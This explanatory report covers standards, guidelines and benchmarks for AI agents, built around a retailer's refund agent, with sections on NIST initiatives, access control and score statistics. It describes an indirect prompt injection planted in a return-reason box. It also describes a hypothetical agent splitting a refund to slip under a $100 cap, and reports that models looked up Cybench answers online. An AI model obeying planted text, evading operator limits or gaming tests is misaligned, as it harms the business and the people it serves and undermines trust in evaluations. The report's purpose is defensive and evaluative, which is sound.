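# Standards and benchmarks for AI agents: how they guide developers and deployers, and how they are kept current

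## What agent standards and agent benchmarks are

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools over many steps to pursue a goal. Agents write and test code, book flights, manage calendars and deal with customers. Developers and deployers rely on published standards, guidelines and benchmarks. Standards and guidelines set out how to build, secure, document and supervise an agent. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, and their scores let people compare agents.

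A retailer that wants an agent to handle refunds would need both standards and benchmarks. When a customer asks for a refund, the agent finds the order, checks it against the shop's returns policy, and either sends the money back or declines. Several companies sell such agents. The retailer has to choose one, decide how much of its own systems the agent can access, and find out how often it will get a refund wrong.

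### Agents, scaffolds and the people responsible

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. NIST limited its questions to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and excluded chatbots that do not act on their own. By that test, a customer service program is an agent if it can pay refunds, but not if it only explains the returns policy.

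The scaffold, which some writers call a harness, is the software around the model that supplies the prompts, tools, memory and limits. In the refund case, the model reads the customer's message and picks a next step, such as looking up an order. The scaffold runs the lookup and passes the result back to the model, which picks another step, and so on until the conversation ends. The retailer can also build limits into the scaffold, such as a block on any refund over $100, whatever the model picks.

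Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from the company that makes the Claude models, treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and scaffold together. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.5, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic corrected faults in the tasks and the marking and moved the model to a less restrictive scaffold. Because Anthropic did not report a score between the two changes, the figures don't show how much the scaffold contributed. Still, the retailer should be wary of a score earned with a different scaffold from the one the seller is offering.

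A developer is an organisation that builds a model or an agent, and a deployer is one that uses an agent in its own operations or product. The retailer is a deployer. The company selling the refund agent and the laboratory that trained the agent's model are developers. If the retailer rents a model and writes its own scaffold, it is both a developer and a deployer.

This vocabulary is not fully settled. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, summarised a workshop of more than 40 experts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, and found no consensus on what an agent is. Some definitions are based on the use of tools, others on the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and some require that the system keep learning. Anthropic (2026) also told NIST in a letter that there was no settled definition, adding that this was in some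 ways healthy for a young field. Tabassi and colleagues prefer to place systems on several scales, such as how autonomous they are, because a definition tied to current technology may leave rules and tests outdated. Without an agreed definition, two documents about "agents" may cover different systems, so the retailer has to check that a document covers software that moves money.

### What a standard can settle

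A *standard* is a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that contains rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. International standards bodies use this definition, and Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, repeats it in its entry for the word (2013). In AI, people also call specifications from industry consortia standards. A guideline is published advice that nobody has to follow unless a law, a contract or a buyer requires it. For example, if a retailer writes a voluntary guideline into its purchase contract, the seller has to comply.

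Documents of this kind bear on three decisions for the retailer. The first is whether the agent can see the whole customer database or only the order under discussion, and whether it can pay refunds of any size or only small ones. The second is which actions to log, in what detail, and how long to keep the logs. The third is who approves unusual refunds and who puts things right when the agent pays the wrong person. The controls that NIST raised in its request include restrictions on data and tools, human approval for consequential actions, continuous monitoring, and ways of undoing what an agent has done.

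These questions are about how to run a business and who is held responsible, so they can't be settled with a test score. The documents cover them only in part. Tabassi and colleagues list two open research problems: what to log and in how much detail, and how to divide liability among developers, deployers, platforms and users.

### What a benchmark can measure

The retailer also wants to know how often the agent completes the job, and it can consult a benchmark for that. *τ-bench* tests customer-service agents, which is close to the retailer's case. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built it at Sierra, a company that makes such agents. It has the parts that most agent benchmarks share.

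The environment is the world the agent acts in during the test. The retail half of τ-bench uses a mock shop. Its database contains 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has fifteen tools for reading and changing it. A written policy covers returns, exchanges and cancellations, and a second language model plays the customer.

A task is one job with a defined start and measure of success. In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The agent sees neither her instructions nor the expected result. It has to find out what she wants by talking to her and check her requests against the policy.

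The grader decides whether the agent did the task. It can be a program, a set of rules, another model or a person. In this example it is a program that makes two checks. It compares the final database with the only correct version, in which the shop has accepted the bottle for return and changed nothing else. It also searches the agent's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent passes if both checks succeed and otherwise scores zero.

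A leaderboard is a table that ranks agents by such scores. In 2024 an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and about 35% of a harder set about airline bookings. On Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, an update from March 2026, text agents with reasoning models score about 85%, but Sierra had changed the tasks in the meantime, so the results are not directly comparable. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, call rankings snapshots. They consider a leaderboard score valid only while the benchmark is still hard enough to separate the best systems and its answers are absent from those systems' training data.

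Even a recent score may not apply to a buyer's own work. The same Sierra release included a new set of tasks at a fictional bank, where the agent must find the relevant rule among 698 internal documents. The best model that Sierra tried there succeeded on about 25% of tasks, and on only 40% when Sierra gave it the exact documents it needed. A buyer might think of both the shop and the bank as "customer service". But a retailer whose returns policy is scattered across years of memos may be closer to the bank, in which case the shop score of 85% would be a poor forecast of how well the agent will do there.

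### Why an agent is harder to test than a chatbot

An evaluator can test a chatbot by sending it a question and comparing the reply with a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this with testing an agent, which means evaluating its policy, the technical term for an agent's whole way of choosing actions as a situation unfolds.

A refund takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. If the agent opens the wrong order at the second step, it may apply the returns policy correctly and still refund the wrong purchase. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) lists failures that a check of answer quality could miss, including tool calls the agent should have made but didn't, gradual drift from the rules, and weak recovery after an error.

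The situation also changes while the agent works, because its actions alter the database it will read next and the customer reveals new facts or asks for something else. In τ-bench, the simulated customer words the same request differently each time, so an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on another. Evaluators therefore run each task several times. They also have to reset the environment between runs, because files left over from one attempt can help or hinder the next.

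An agent's mistakes can also have side effects, such as money lost to a bad refund, whereas a customer can ignore a bad answer. Evaluators usually test the agent in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the real systems where it can fail without lasting harm, and rely more on what happened there than on what the agent reported. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that says it has booked a flight is judged by whether a reservation exists in the database.

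The hardest problem for test designers may be that there is often more than one right way to do a job. A refund agent can look up the order first or verify the customer first, and it can ask one question or four. Anthropic found graders too brittle when they require a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches the designers had not foreseen. In a later version of τ-bench, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer, but the grader marked it as a failure.

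Checking only the final state avoids some of this but can miss policy violations that a retailer would care about. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could still pass after processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm, as the shop's policy requires. Anthropic's sketch of a refund test combines several graders. One confirms that the refund went through, another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and paid no more than $100, and a second model judges whether the agent explained the outcome clearly.

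These complications have also shaped guidance on testing. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network concerned with AI measurement, published a guide to testing practice that does not cover agent tests. The network noted that many of the guide's practices still applied to agents, but that reliability, scaffold design and sandbox settings raised further questions of method.

### How each depends on the other

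Standards and laws often call for evidence without naming a specific test. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect "the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar point out that the law gives little further detail about what these evaluations should contain. They note that NIST's risk management framework likewise calls for documented test sets and metrics but does not prescribe how much testing is enough. They interpret this lack of detail as deliberate, because detailed technical rules would soon be obsolete. Developers and deployers therefore have to decide what evidence to provide, and a benchmark score is often the easiest option.

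People who run benchmarks also need guidance, or their scores will not be comparable. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guideline in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST wrote the guideline for developers, deployers and outside evaluators, and expects it to help buyers too. NIST also acknowledged that automated benchmarks cannot meet every purpose, though they suit organisations short of time, expertise or money. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) then presented research on agent reliability to the drafters. Research on how to measure agents can therefore influence the guideline and, through it, later benchmark scores.

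Both kinds of guidance also rest on an assumption about what agents can do at the time of writing. NIST launched a programme of agent standards in February 2026 on the premise that agents could work on their own for hours. A control that suits such an agent, such as having a clerk read the log each evening, may fail with one that runs for a week. Yao and colleagues made a similar assumption in 2024. They kept their shop as simple as they could while still making it too hard for the agents of the day, and suggested medical, tax or legal tasks for later, more capable agents.

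### Faulty, aged and gamed guidance

Some guidance is wrong from the start. Princeton University's leaderboard page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* carries a warning that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. An agent that follows the rules correctly can lose marks on these tasks. A standard would also have been useless from the start if it had required the retailer to keep records of the agent's messages to customers but not of its payments.

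Other guidance was sound when it was written but is now out of date. The 2024 score for GPT-4o may be a fair record of that agent, but it is little help in judging the agents a retailer can buy now. Rules for an agent that only drafts refunds for a clerk to approve also go out of date once the agent starts paying customers directly.

Guidance can also fail because people treat it as a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose retailers start buying whichever refund agent tops a leaderboard. Developers then have a reason to raise the score by any means, and tuning an agent to those particular tasks may be cheaper than making it better at refunds. Tabassi and colleagues warn that strong benchmark scores can then hide brittle or unsafe behaviour elsewhere.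 Standards can fail in the same way. For example, a seller can meet a requirement for logs with files that no investigator could use.

The law describes a tendency, and a measure can sometimes stay useful after it becomes a target. Anthropic advises teams to write tests first and then improve the agent until it passes them, which deliberately makes the tests a target. This works as long as doing the job is the only practical way to raise the score, so Anthropic also tells teams to design tasks and graders that an agent cannot pass through a loophole.

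The remedy depends on the kind of failure. Wrong answer keys need correcting, outdated tasks need replacing, and gaming calls for graders that are harder to exploit or tasks that developers have not seen. A benchmark can need more than one of these remedies at once. Sierra's 2026 update corrected many of the old airline and retail tasks, partly through contributions to its public code, but the corrected tasks are also public, so developers can still train agents on them.

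## What the standards and guidelines ask developers and deployers to do

No single document covers everything a retailer needs to settle before it lets an agent pay refunds. Management standards cover how a company organises its AI work, while threat lists describe ways an agent can go wrong. Governments write rules for their own agencies and advice for everyone else, and engineers write protocols so that one company's agent can use another company's tools. The agent's seller may claim to follow any of these, and the retailer learns something different from each claim.

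### Managing the company and listing the threats

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. To meet the standard, an organisation has to run and keep improving an *AI management system*, with written policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets the requirements.

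The certificate covers how the company manages AI, not how a particular agent behaves. At the retailer, an auditor might ask who is responsible for the refund agent, when the retailer last assessed the agent's risks, and what it did about the problems it found. The auditor would not normally test whether the agent refuses a return that arrives two weeks late. A company with a sound management system can still deploy a bad agent, but it should notice the problem sooner than a company without one.

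Threat lists deal more directly with the software. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. In December 2025 it released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which includes hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools and abusing its identity and privileges. Developers can use such a list at the design stage to work out what would stop each threat.

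Goal hijacking often works by *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a customer could write in the "reason for return" box that the shop has already approved a $900 refund. The agent has to read the box to do its job, and it may treat the sentence as an instruction.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* summarises the substantive comments on agent security that more than 80 organisations and individuals sent to NIST in March 2026. Respondents broadly agreed that indirect prompt injection was the leading threat. Some cited attacks that adapted to a model's defences and got through more than 90% of the time. Several companies therefore argued that developers need at least one safeguard that sits outside the model and follows fixed rules. In the retailer's case, the payment system could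 refuse any refund over $100, whatever the agent had read in the box.

### Rules for agencies and advice for companies

The Australian Government has added an addendum on agents to its technical standard for AI in government agencies. The addendum covers a system from design to retirement and pairs each group of requirements with a risk. For example, agents may keep too much personal data, so agencies must define what an agent's memory contains, how long it lasts and when to delete it. Errors can also cascade when nobody has specified which steps a person must approve, so agencies must build those approval points into the workflow.

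The Australian Government says agencies "must" test agents against unexpected inputs and evaluate how each agent interacts with its tools, environment and memory. For tools, this includes checking whether the agent picks the right one and passes it accurate parameters. For a refund agent, the parameters would be the order number and the amount. The criterion on unexpected inputs has nine parts, including measuring how often each agent completes its task and reviewing the system periodically.

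None of these testing criteria has a pass mark. An agency that measured a success rate of 70% would still have to decide whether that was good enough. The lack of a pass mark is probably unavoidable in a document that covers every agency, since an error rate that is tolerable for sorting enquiries would be intolerable for stopping someone's benefits. But two agencies can both comply even if their agents differ greatly in quality.

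The addendum also asks for human oversight and suggests a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement, where the agent runs by itself while people watch and intervene when necessary. For this to work, agencies need logs that a reviewer can follow. The rules apply to Australian agencies, so a private retailer could follow them but would not have to.

The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for companies. It asks them to assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep people accountable for what the agent does, and apply technical controls throughout the agent's life. It also gives end users some responsibility, so it asks companies to inform and train them. For example, a retailer following the framework would tell customers they are dealing with an agent and teach its clerks what the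 agent can and cannot do.

### Protocols that connect agents

A protocol is a set of rules for how programs exchange messages. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a consistent way for agents to discover and use outside tools, data and services. Without a shared protocol, the retailer's engineers would have to write separate connectors for the order database, the payment service and the courier's tracking system, and might have to redo them all if they changed agents.

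Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025 to connect agents to one another. The retailer's refund agent could use it to ask a courier's agent whether a parcel had come back. Green (2026) points out in *AI Agent Standards* that MCP, A2A and most related protocols solve different problems at different layers, so a company may well use several together.

Developers can easily check that an agent's messages have the form a protocol requires, but an agent that complies can still refund the wrong order. Protocols also leave part of their security to other standards. MCP, for example, relies on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account without sharing the password.

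Some dangers come from useful features. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent ask a person for more information partway through a job. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agents and identity, warns that an agent could use elicitation to ask for a password and then act as that person. The MCP specification advises against using elicitation for sensitive information, but that helps only if the people who build the tools follow the advice.

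### The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative

The US government's main effort on agent standards began on 17 February 2026. The NIST centre responsible for AI launched it with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST reasoned that agents are of limited use unless they can work with outside systems and a company's own data. It warned that the market might fragment and adoption might stall if buyers did not trust agents or if products could not work together. NIST also aimed to cement American dominance in the technology, so the initiative is a trade policy as well as a safety programme.

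NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) has three pillars. Under the pillar on industry-led standards, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can build on. It also works to keep the United States a leader in international standards bodies. Under the pillar on protocols, NIST tries to identify what prevents agents from different makers from working together, and the National Science Foundation invests in open-source software and its security. The research pillar covers how to verify agents' identities and how to test their security in ways that help protocol designers and let consumers compare products.

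NIST sought comment in three ways. Its request for information on agent security, issued in January before the initiative, closed on 9 March. Booth and colleagues asked in a concept paper how existing identity standards might apply to agents, and comments were due by 2 April. NIST also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on barriers to adoption in particular sectors, which were finance, health care and education according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Pillsbury told clients that the initiative was not binding but that NIST's frameworks often become part of purchasing requirements and regulators' expectations.

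The first substantial output was a digest of the replies. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats were slowing adoption. Respondents also thought that basic cybersecurity principles still applied but needed adapting. According to the Technology Policy Institute, the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than build a separate regime. Amazon and Microsoft were among those who made this request.

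Work on identity went furthest. The August post, which drew on comments on the concept paper, described bad habits in early deployments, such as lending an agent an employee's password. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that software presents to prove it has permission. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October as the second post in the series that began in August. NIST had promised that this post would set out principles for identity and authorisation that would still apply as agents develop. The tenets are design advice, and a seller cannot be certified for following them.

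The larger deliverables were still missing in December. Booth and colleagues had proposed that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide explaining how to build them. Galluzzo (2026) counted more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper but still called the demonstration "planned" in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a summary of a conference talk scheduled for 10 November.

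NIST also intends to write control overlays for agents. Its publication SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for information systems, and an overlay is a selection of those controls adapted to one kind of system. In early December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. NIST had made the most progress on an overlay for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies, but that was only an annotated outline. Companies therefore did not yet have a ready-made list of NIST controls for their agents.

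That title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US departments and agencies to use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence". The overlays cover the same ordinary systems as before.

### Joint practices for incidents

The new vocabulary also appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Its ten practices cover preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting. The agencies wrote these voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say that deployers of such agents may also find them useful.

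The agencies had to define what counts as an incident. Anthropic and Microsoft had told NIST in the spring that existing federal definitions did not fit an agent that causes harm while using its legitimate access. The October definition covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breach the limits its operator set. For example, if the refund agent had a $100 limit and split a $300 refund into three payments without being told to, a significant breach of this kind could count as an incident. If a customer used a hidden instruction to trick the agent into making the same payments, the agencies would treat this as an attack by the customer.

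Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objected in December that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Its ten practices include coordinating with affected parties, and they advise operators to set up a channel for outsiders to report problems. But both are voluntary, and a company whose systems are damaged by someone else's agent gets no right to be told.

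### One requirement in detail: limiting and revoking access

Nearly every document on agent security has some version of the rule that an agent should have only the access it needs. The rule is short, but the people who apply it have a lot left to work out, as the example of the retailer's computers shows.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to limit an agent's access to "what is necessary to perform intended tasks", which security engineers call *least privilege*. The Australian Government requires agencies to test that agents stay within their access controls. Agencies must also decommission agents securely, because an agent that isn't properly shut down may still have access to systems.

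The retailer first has to give the agent its own identity. If the refund agent logs in with a clerk's password, the payment system cannot distinguish the agent from the clerk, and the agent can do everything the clerk can. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry guideline, recommends a unique, short-lived identity for each agent.

Next the retailer has to decide what the identity allows. With OAuth, the process could run as follows:

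1. A customer opens a conversation, and the scaffold asks the retailer's authorisation server for a token.
2. The server issues a token that covers this customer's orders and refunds of up to $100, and that expires after 15 minutes.
3. The agent sends the token with every request to the order database or the payment service.
4. The database or payment service checks the token and refuses anything outside its terms.

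The quick alternative is an API key, a fixed code that often opens a whole service and works until somebody cancels it. NIST warns in its August post that such keys turn up unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it. A thief can also use an ordinary token until it expires, so NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a technique in which the agent must also prove that it holds a secret key matched to the token. Basic OAuth permissions, such as "may issue refunds", tend to be too coarse to express the amount limit, but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests can express finer terms, such as a maximum sum.

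To revoke access, the retailer disables the agent's identity so that the server issues no more tokens. Tokens already issued may keep working until they expire, unless the payment service checks each one with the server. With 15-minute tokens, an agent that made four refunds a minute at the $100 limit could pay out another $6,000 after the retailer disabled its identity. Tokens that expire sooner reduce that sum but put more load on the server, and checking every token slows each refund a little.

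A written policy of least privilege is weak evidence that an agent's access is limited. An auditor would want a list of the agent's actual permissions and logs that record its actions under its own name. Test results would be even better. The retailer could have the agent request another customer's order and attempt a $101 refund, then keep a record of both refusals. It could also disable the agent mid-conversation and time how long the payment service keeps accepting its requests. After the agent is retired, a search should find no tokens or keys that still work.

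No test can settle what access is "necessary", so that is left to judgement. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable at deployment, and they leave the question open. A warranty claim might require the refund agent to look at a customer's orders from three years ago. If the token excludes old orders, the agent can't check honest customers' warranty claims on them. If it includes every customer's old orders, a hijacked agent can read far more than most refunds require.

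NIST warns that starting an agent with narrow access and having it ask a clerk whenever it needs more leads to *consent fatigue*. Attackers already exploit this weakness by sending repeated login prompts until the victim taps "approve". A clerk who sees 200 requests a day from an agent may soon approve them all, and the log will then record human approval for decisions that no human considered. So the retailer has to choose the few requests that a person should review, and that choice depends on its losses, staff and customers.

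Permissions also don't control what an agent does with the access it has, as a reader objected in a comment on NIST's post. The refund agent could keep every payment under $100 and still pay the wrong people. The agent that splits a refund into three payments would also stay within the limit, unless the retailer caps the total for each order. Least privilege limits the damage, but the retailer needs other checks to find out whether refunds are correct.

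The design above assumes one agent acting for one person. WorkOS, a company that sells login and access software, notes that difficulties begin when one agent starts a second, which then calls a third. If the refund agent consults the courier's agent, the courier's agent should receive the tracking number but not the customer's purchase history, and any permission it passes on should be narrower than its own. Engineers are drafting a specification called Transaction Tokens for this purpose. Until such work matures, a retailer can avoid much of the problem by keeping its chains of agents short.

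### Who can check compliance, and whether compliance helps

The documents differ in their intended readers and in what an outsider can verify.

| Document | Written for | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | The company's management system, with a certificate if it passes |
| OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Developers and security teams | Whether the team designed and tested against each threat |
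| Australian Government addendum | Australian government agencies | Each criterion, though the testing criteria have no pass marks |
| Singapore's framework | Companies that build or deploy agents | The company's account of its own measures |
| MCP and A2A | Engineers connecting agents | Whether messages follow the specification |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Mainly organisations that train or test very capable agents | Whether the controls and response plans exist and work in drills |

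The most formal kind of audit, the one for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, examines the agent's behaviour least directly. The retailer needs tests of the agent at work to learn whether refunds go to the right people, which is why the Australian addendum requires measured success rates.

Publishers rely mostly on reasoning and past experience to judge whether following these documents reduces failures. The Australian Government links every statement to a risk but gives no figures for how much the statement lowers it. NIST recommends short-lived tokens because stolen and misused long-lived ones have caused many serious security incidents. Those incidents are good evidence that long-lived tokens are dangerous, but weaker evidence of how well short-lived tokens would work with agents, because the incidents involved ordinary software and NIST expects agents to look for weaknesses and stray credentials.

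A comparison between companies that follow a guideline and companies that don't would be hard to interpret. In its January request, NIST was still asking how widely developers and deployers had adopted the relevant guidelines and what was stopping them. Even good adoption figures wouldn't settle the matter, because careful companies are more likely to follow guidelines and would probably have fewer failures anyway. An experiment is more practical for a single control. A tester can run the same agent against the same attacks with the control on and off, and count the unauthorised refunds. Nobody can switch a whole management system on and off like that, so the benefits of ISO/IEC 42001 will be much harder to measure than those of a payment cap.

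Critics also complain that lists of controls turn into paperwork. Another reader of NIST's August post argued that companies adopt bad practices because they are the fastest way to get an agent working "on a Friday afternoon", and that guidance will not change this. The reader's company sells an alternative, but the argument holds anyway, because a team under pressure can write "least privilege" in a form and leave the agent running on a clerk's password. Paperwork also burdens some firms more than others. The App Association, which represents small developers, asked NIST not to assume that every firm has the resources of the largest cloud companies, because rules based on that assumption would shut small firms out.

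NIST accepts part of the objection, conceding in its post that consumers, at least, will keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure option is also easy. That is a reason for the planned practice guide, since a small firm can copy a working example more easily than it can interpret a principle. Those who want NIST to extend its existing frameworks can reply similarly that a company already following SP 800-53 would need to read only a supplement rather than a second set of rules.

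The objection is weakest where software enforces the control. If the payment service is set to reject a $101 refund, it does so regardless of the paperwork, and an auditor can watch it happen. The objection is much stronger for requirements such as accountability and meaningful oversight, where the usual proof is a document that a company can produce without doing the work.

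## How an agent's test runs become a score

A score such as "80% on 500 tasks" sums up hundreds of test runs in one number. The people who run the test decide which tools the agent gets, how long it can work, how many attempts count and how to combine the results, and any of these decisions can change the score. Suppose a testing firm builds a mock shop with 500 refund tasks, and a seller advertises to retailers that its agent scored 80% there. To judge that claim, a retailer needs to know how the firm ran the agent and how much chance could have affected the score.

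### From a task to a pass or a fail

The path from task to published figure has six steps:

1. The firm writes a task, such as a customer who wants to return a kettle bought 40 days ago, and loads the environment with the orders, the returns policy and the simulated customer.
2. It connects the model to a scaffold, with a prompt, a set of tools, and limits on time and spending.
3. It starts the agent and logs every message and tool call until the agent finishes or reaches a limit.
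4. A grader compares the outcome with the expected one and records a pass or a fail.
5. The firm resets the shop, works through the other tasks in the same way, and combines the marks into a percentage. Evaluators call this last part aggregation.
6. The seller publishes the percentage, often beside the scores of rival agents.

The choice of tools can make a task easier or harder. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days. If a tool reports whether an order is still returnable, the agent only has to read the answer. If the tool gives only the purchase date, the agent also has to find the rule and count the days, so it has more chances to make a mistake.

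A limit on tool calls can also affect the score. An agent that rereads the policy before each payment might make 30 calls on a task that a hastier agent finishes in 12, so the careful agent would fail under a limit of 20 calls. Users can also set many models to reason for longer before acting. More reasoning generally improves results but costs more, according to *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). A score from the highest reasoning setting may therefore come from an agent that is too expensive for the retailer to run.

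The firm also needs a rule for runs that break down through no fault of the agent. Suppose the mock payment service crashes in 15 of the 500 runs, and the agent passes 400 of the other 485. The score is 80% if the firm counts the crashes as failures, but 82.5% if it leaves them out.

Internet access can help an agent do the job, but it can also let it look up the answers. NIST examined logs from Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI's GPT-5 used a flag or walkthrough found online to solve a challenge in three instances, and o3, also from OpenAI, did so in one. NIST found no such cases for the other models it tested, so internet access did not help every model equally.

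Even the model's name does not fully identify what the firm tested. Several companies may host the same model, and NAAIMES warns that their versions can differ materially in capability. For example, one host may limit the model to less text at once, or store its numbers at lower precision to save memory. NAAIMES advises evaluators to try a few tasks first and investigate if the results are far from the developer's own.

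Graders can also introduce errors by passing bad work or failing good work. When the grader is another model, NAAIMES asks evaluators to check a sample of its marks against human judgement.

### How far chance can move a pass rate

The agent passed 400 of the firm's 500 tasks. With another 500 tasks of the same kind, it would have met some easier and some harder customers, and its score would have come out a little higher or lower. Statisticians measure this variation with the *standard error*. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the formula is:

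standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 500, the standard error is √(0.16 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the result is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. If the firm repeated the test many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the agent's true pass rate on such tasks.

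Because n is under a square root, the firm needs four times as many tasks to halve the margin of error. At the same pass rate, the margin is about 11 points either way for a benchmark with 50 tasks, like the original airline part of τ-bench, and about 1.8 points for one with 2,000.

The formula also treats every task as a separate piece of evidence. If the firm had written 50 tasks and made ten slightly different versions of each, an agent that failed one version would probably fail the other nine. In the worst case, those 500 tasks would provide no more evidence than 50, and the margin would be 11 points rather than 3.5.

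The gap between two agents' scores has a wider margin of error than either score alone, because chance affects both. Suppose a rival agent scores 77% on the same 500 tasks. If the firm treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is √(0.018² + 0.019²), or about 2.6 points. The 95% interval for the 3-point gap then runs from about −2 to +8, so the rival might be the better agent.

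The firm can do better by comparing the agents task by task. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends this approach because both agents attempt the same tasks, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

 
The paper (2026) also favours reporting an interval for the size of the gap over a bare verdict of "significant" or "not significant".

Suppose the first agent alone passed 25 tasks, the rival alone passed 10, and the two had the same result on the other 465. The gap is still 15 tasks, or 3 points. Its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, where b is 25, c is 10 and n is 500, which gives about 1.2 points. The interval now runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points, so the first agent is probably better on tasks of this kind. This calculation requires both agents' results for each task, so a buyer who sees only two totals on a leaderboard cannot make it.

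### One success in eight tries, or eight out of eight

Evaluators who run each task several times can report the results in two very different ways. *Pass@k* is the chance of at least one success in k tries, while *pass^k* is the chance of success in all k. If every try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the formulas are:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

| Chance of success in one try | Number of tries (k) | At least one success | Success in every try |
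|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 99.99% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 8 | Over 99.99% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 97% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 8 | 99.9% | 1.7% |

A seller could therefore describe an agent that succeeds 60% of the time as 99.9% successful, as long as it discloses that the agent gets eight tries. That figure may be useful to a programmer who can run eight attempts at a piece of code, test them and keep one that works. But the retailer can't choose the correct refund after sending a customer eight of them, so it should care more about the chance that the agent succeeds on every try.

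Both formulas assume that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. This rarely holds across a whole benchmark, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent always passes 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest. Its average is 0.9, but it passes 90% of the tasks eight times in a row, not the 43% that independent tries would give. Extra tries also don't raise its score.

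Real agents fall in between. GPT-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single try, and Yao and colleagues found that it passed about 25% of them eight times out of eight. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, the second figure would have been only about 2%. It was higher because GPT-4o was much more dependable on some tasks than on others. When tasks differ in difficulty, calculating from the average success rate underestimates pass^k and overestimates pass@k. Evaluators can avoid this error by running every task k times and counting the tasks with at least one success for pass@k, or with k successes for pass^k.

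Results from repeated tries at the same task can also be correlated, even if the evaluator resets the environment each time. One outage could spoil all eight tries. Spreading the runs over several days makes this less likely.

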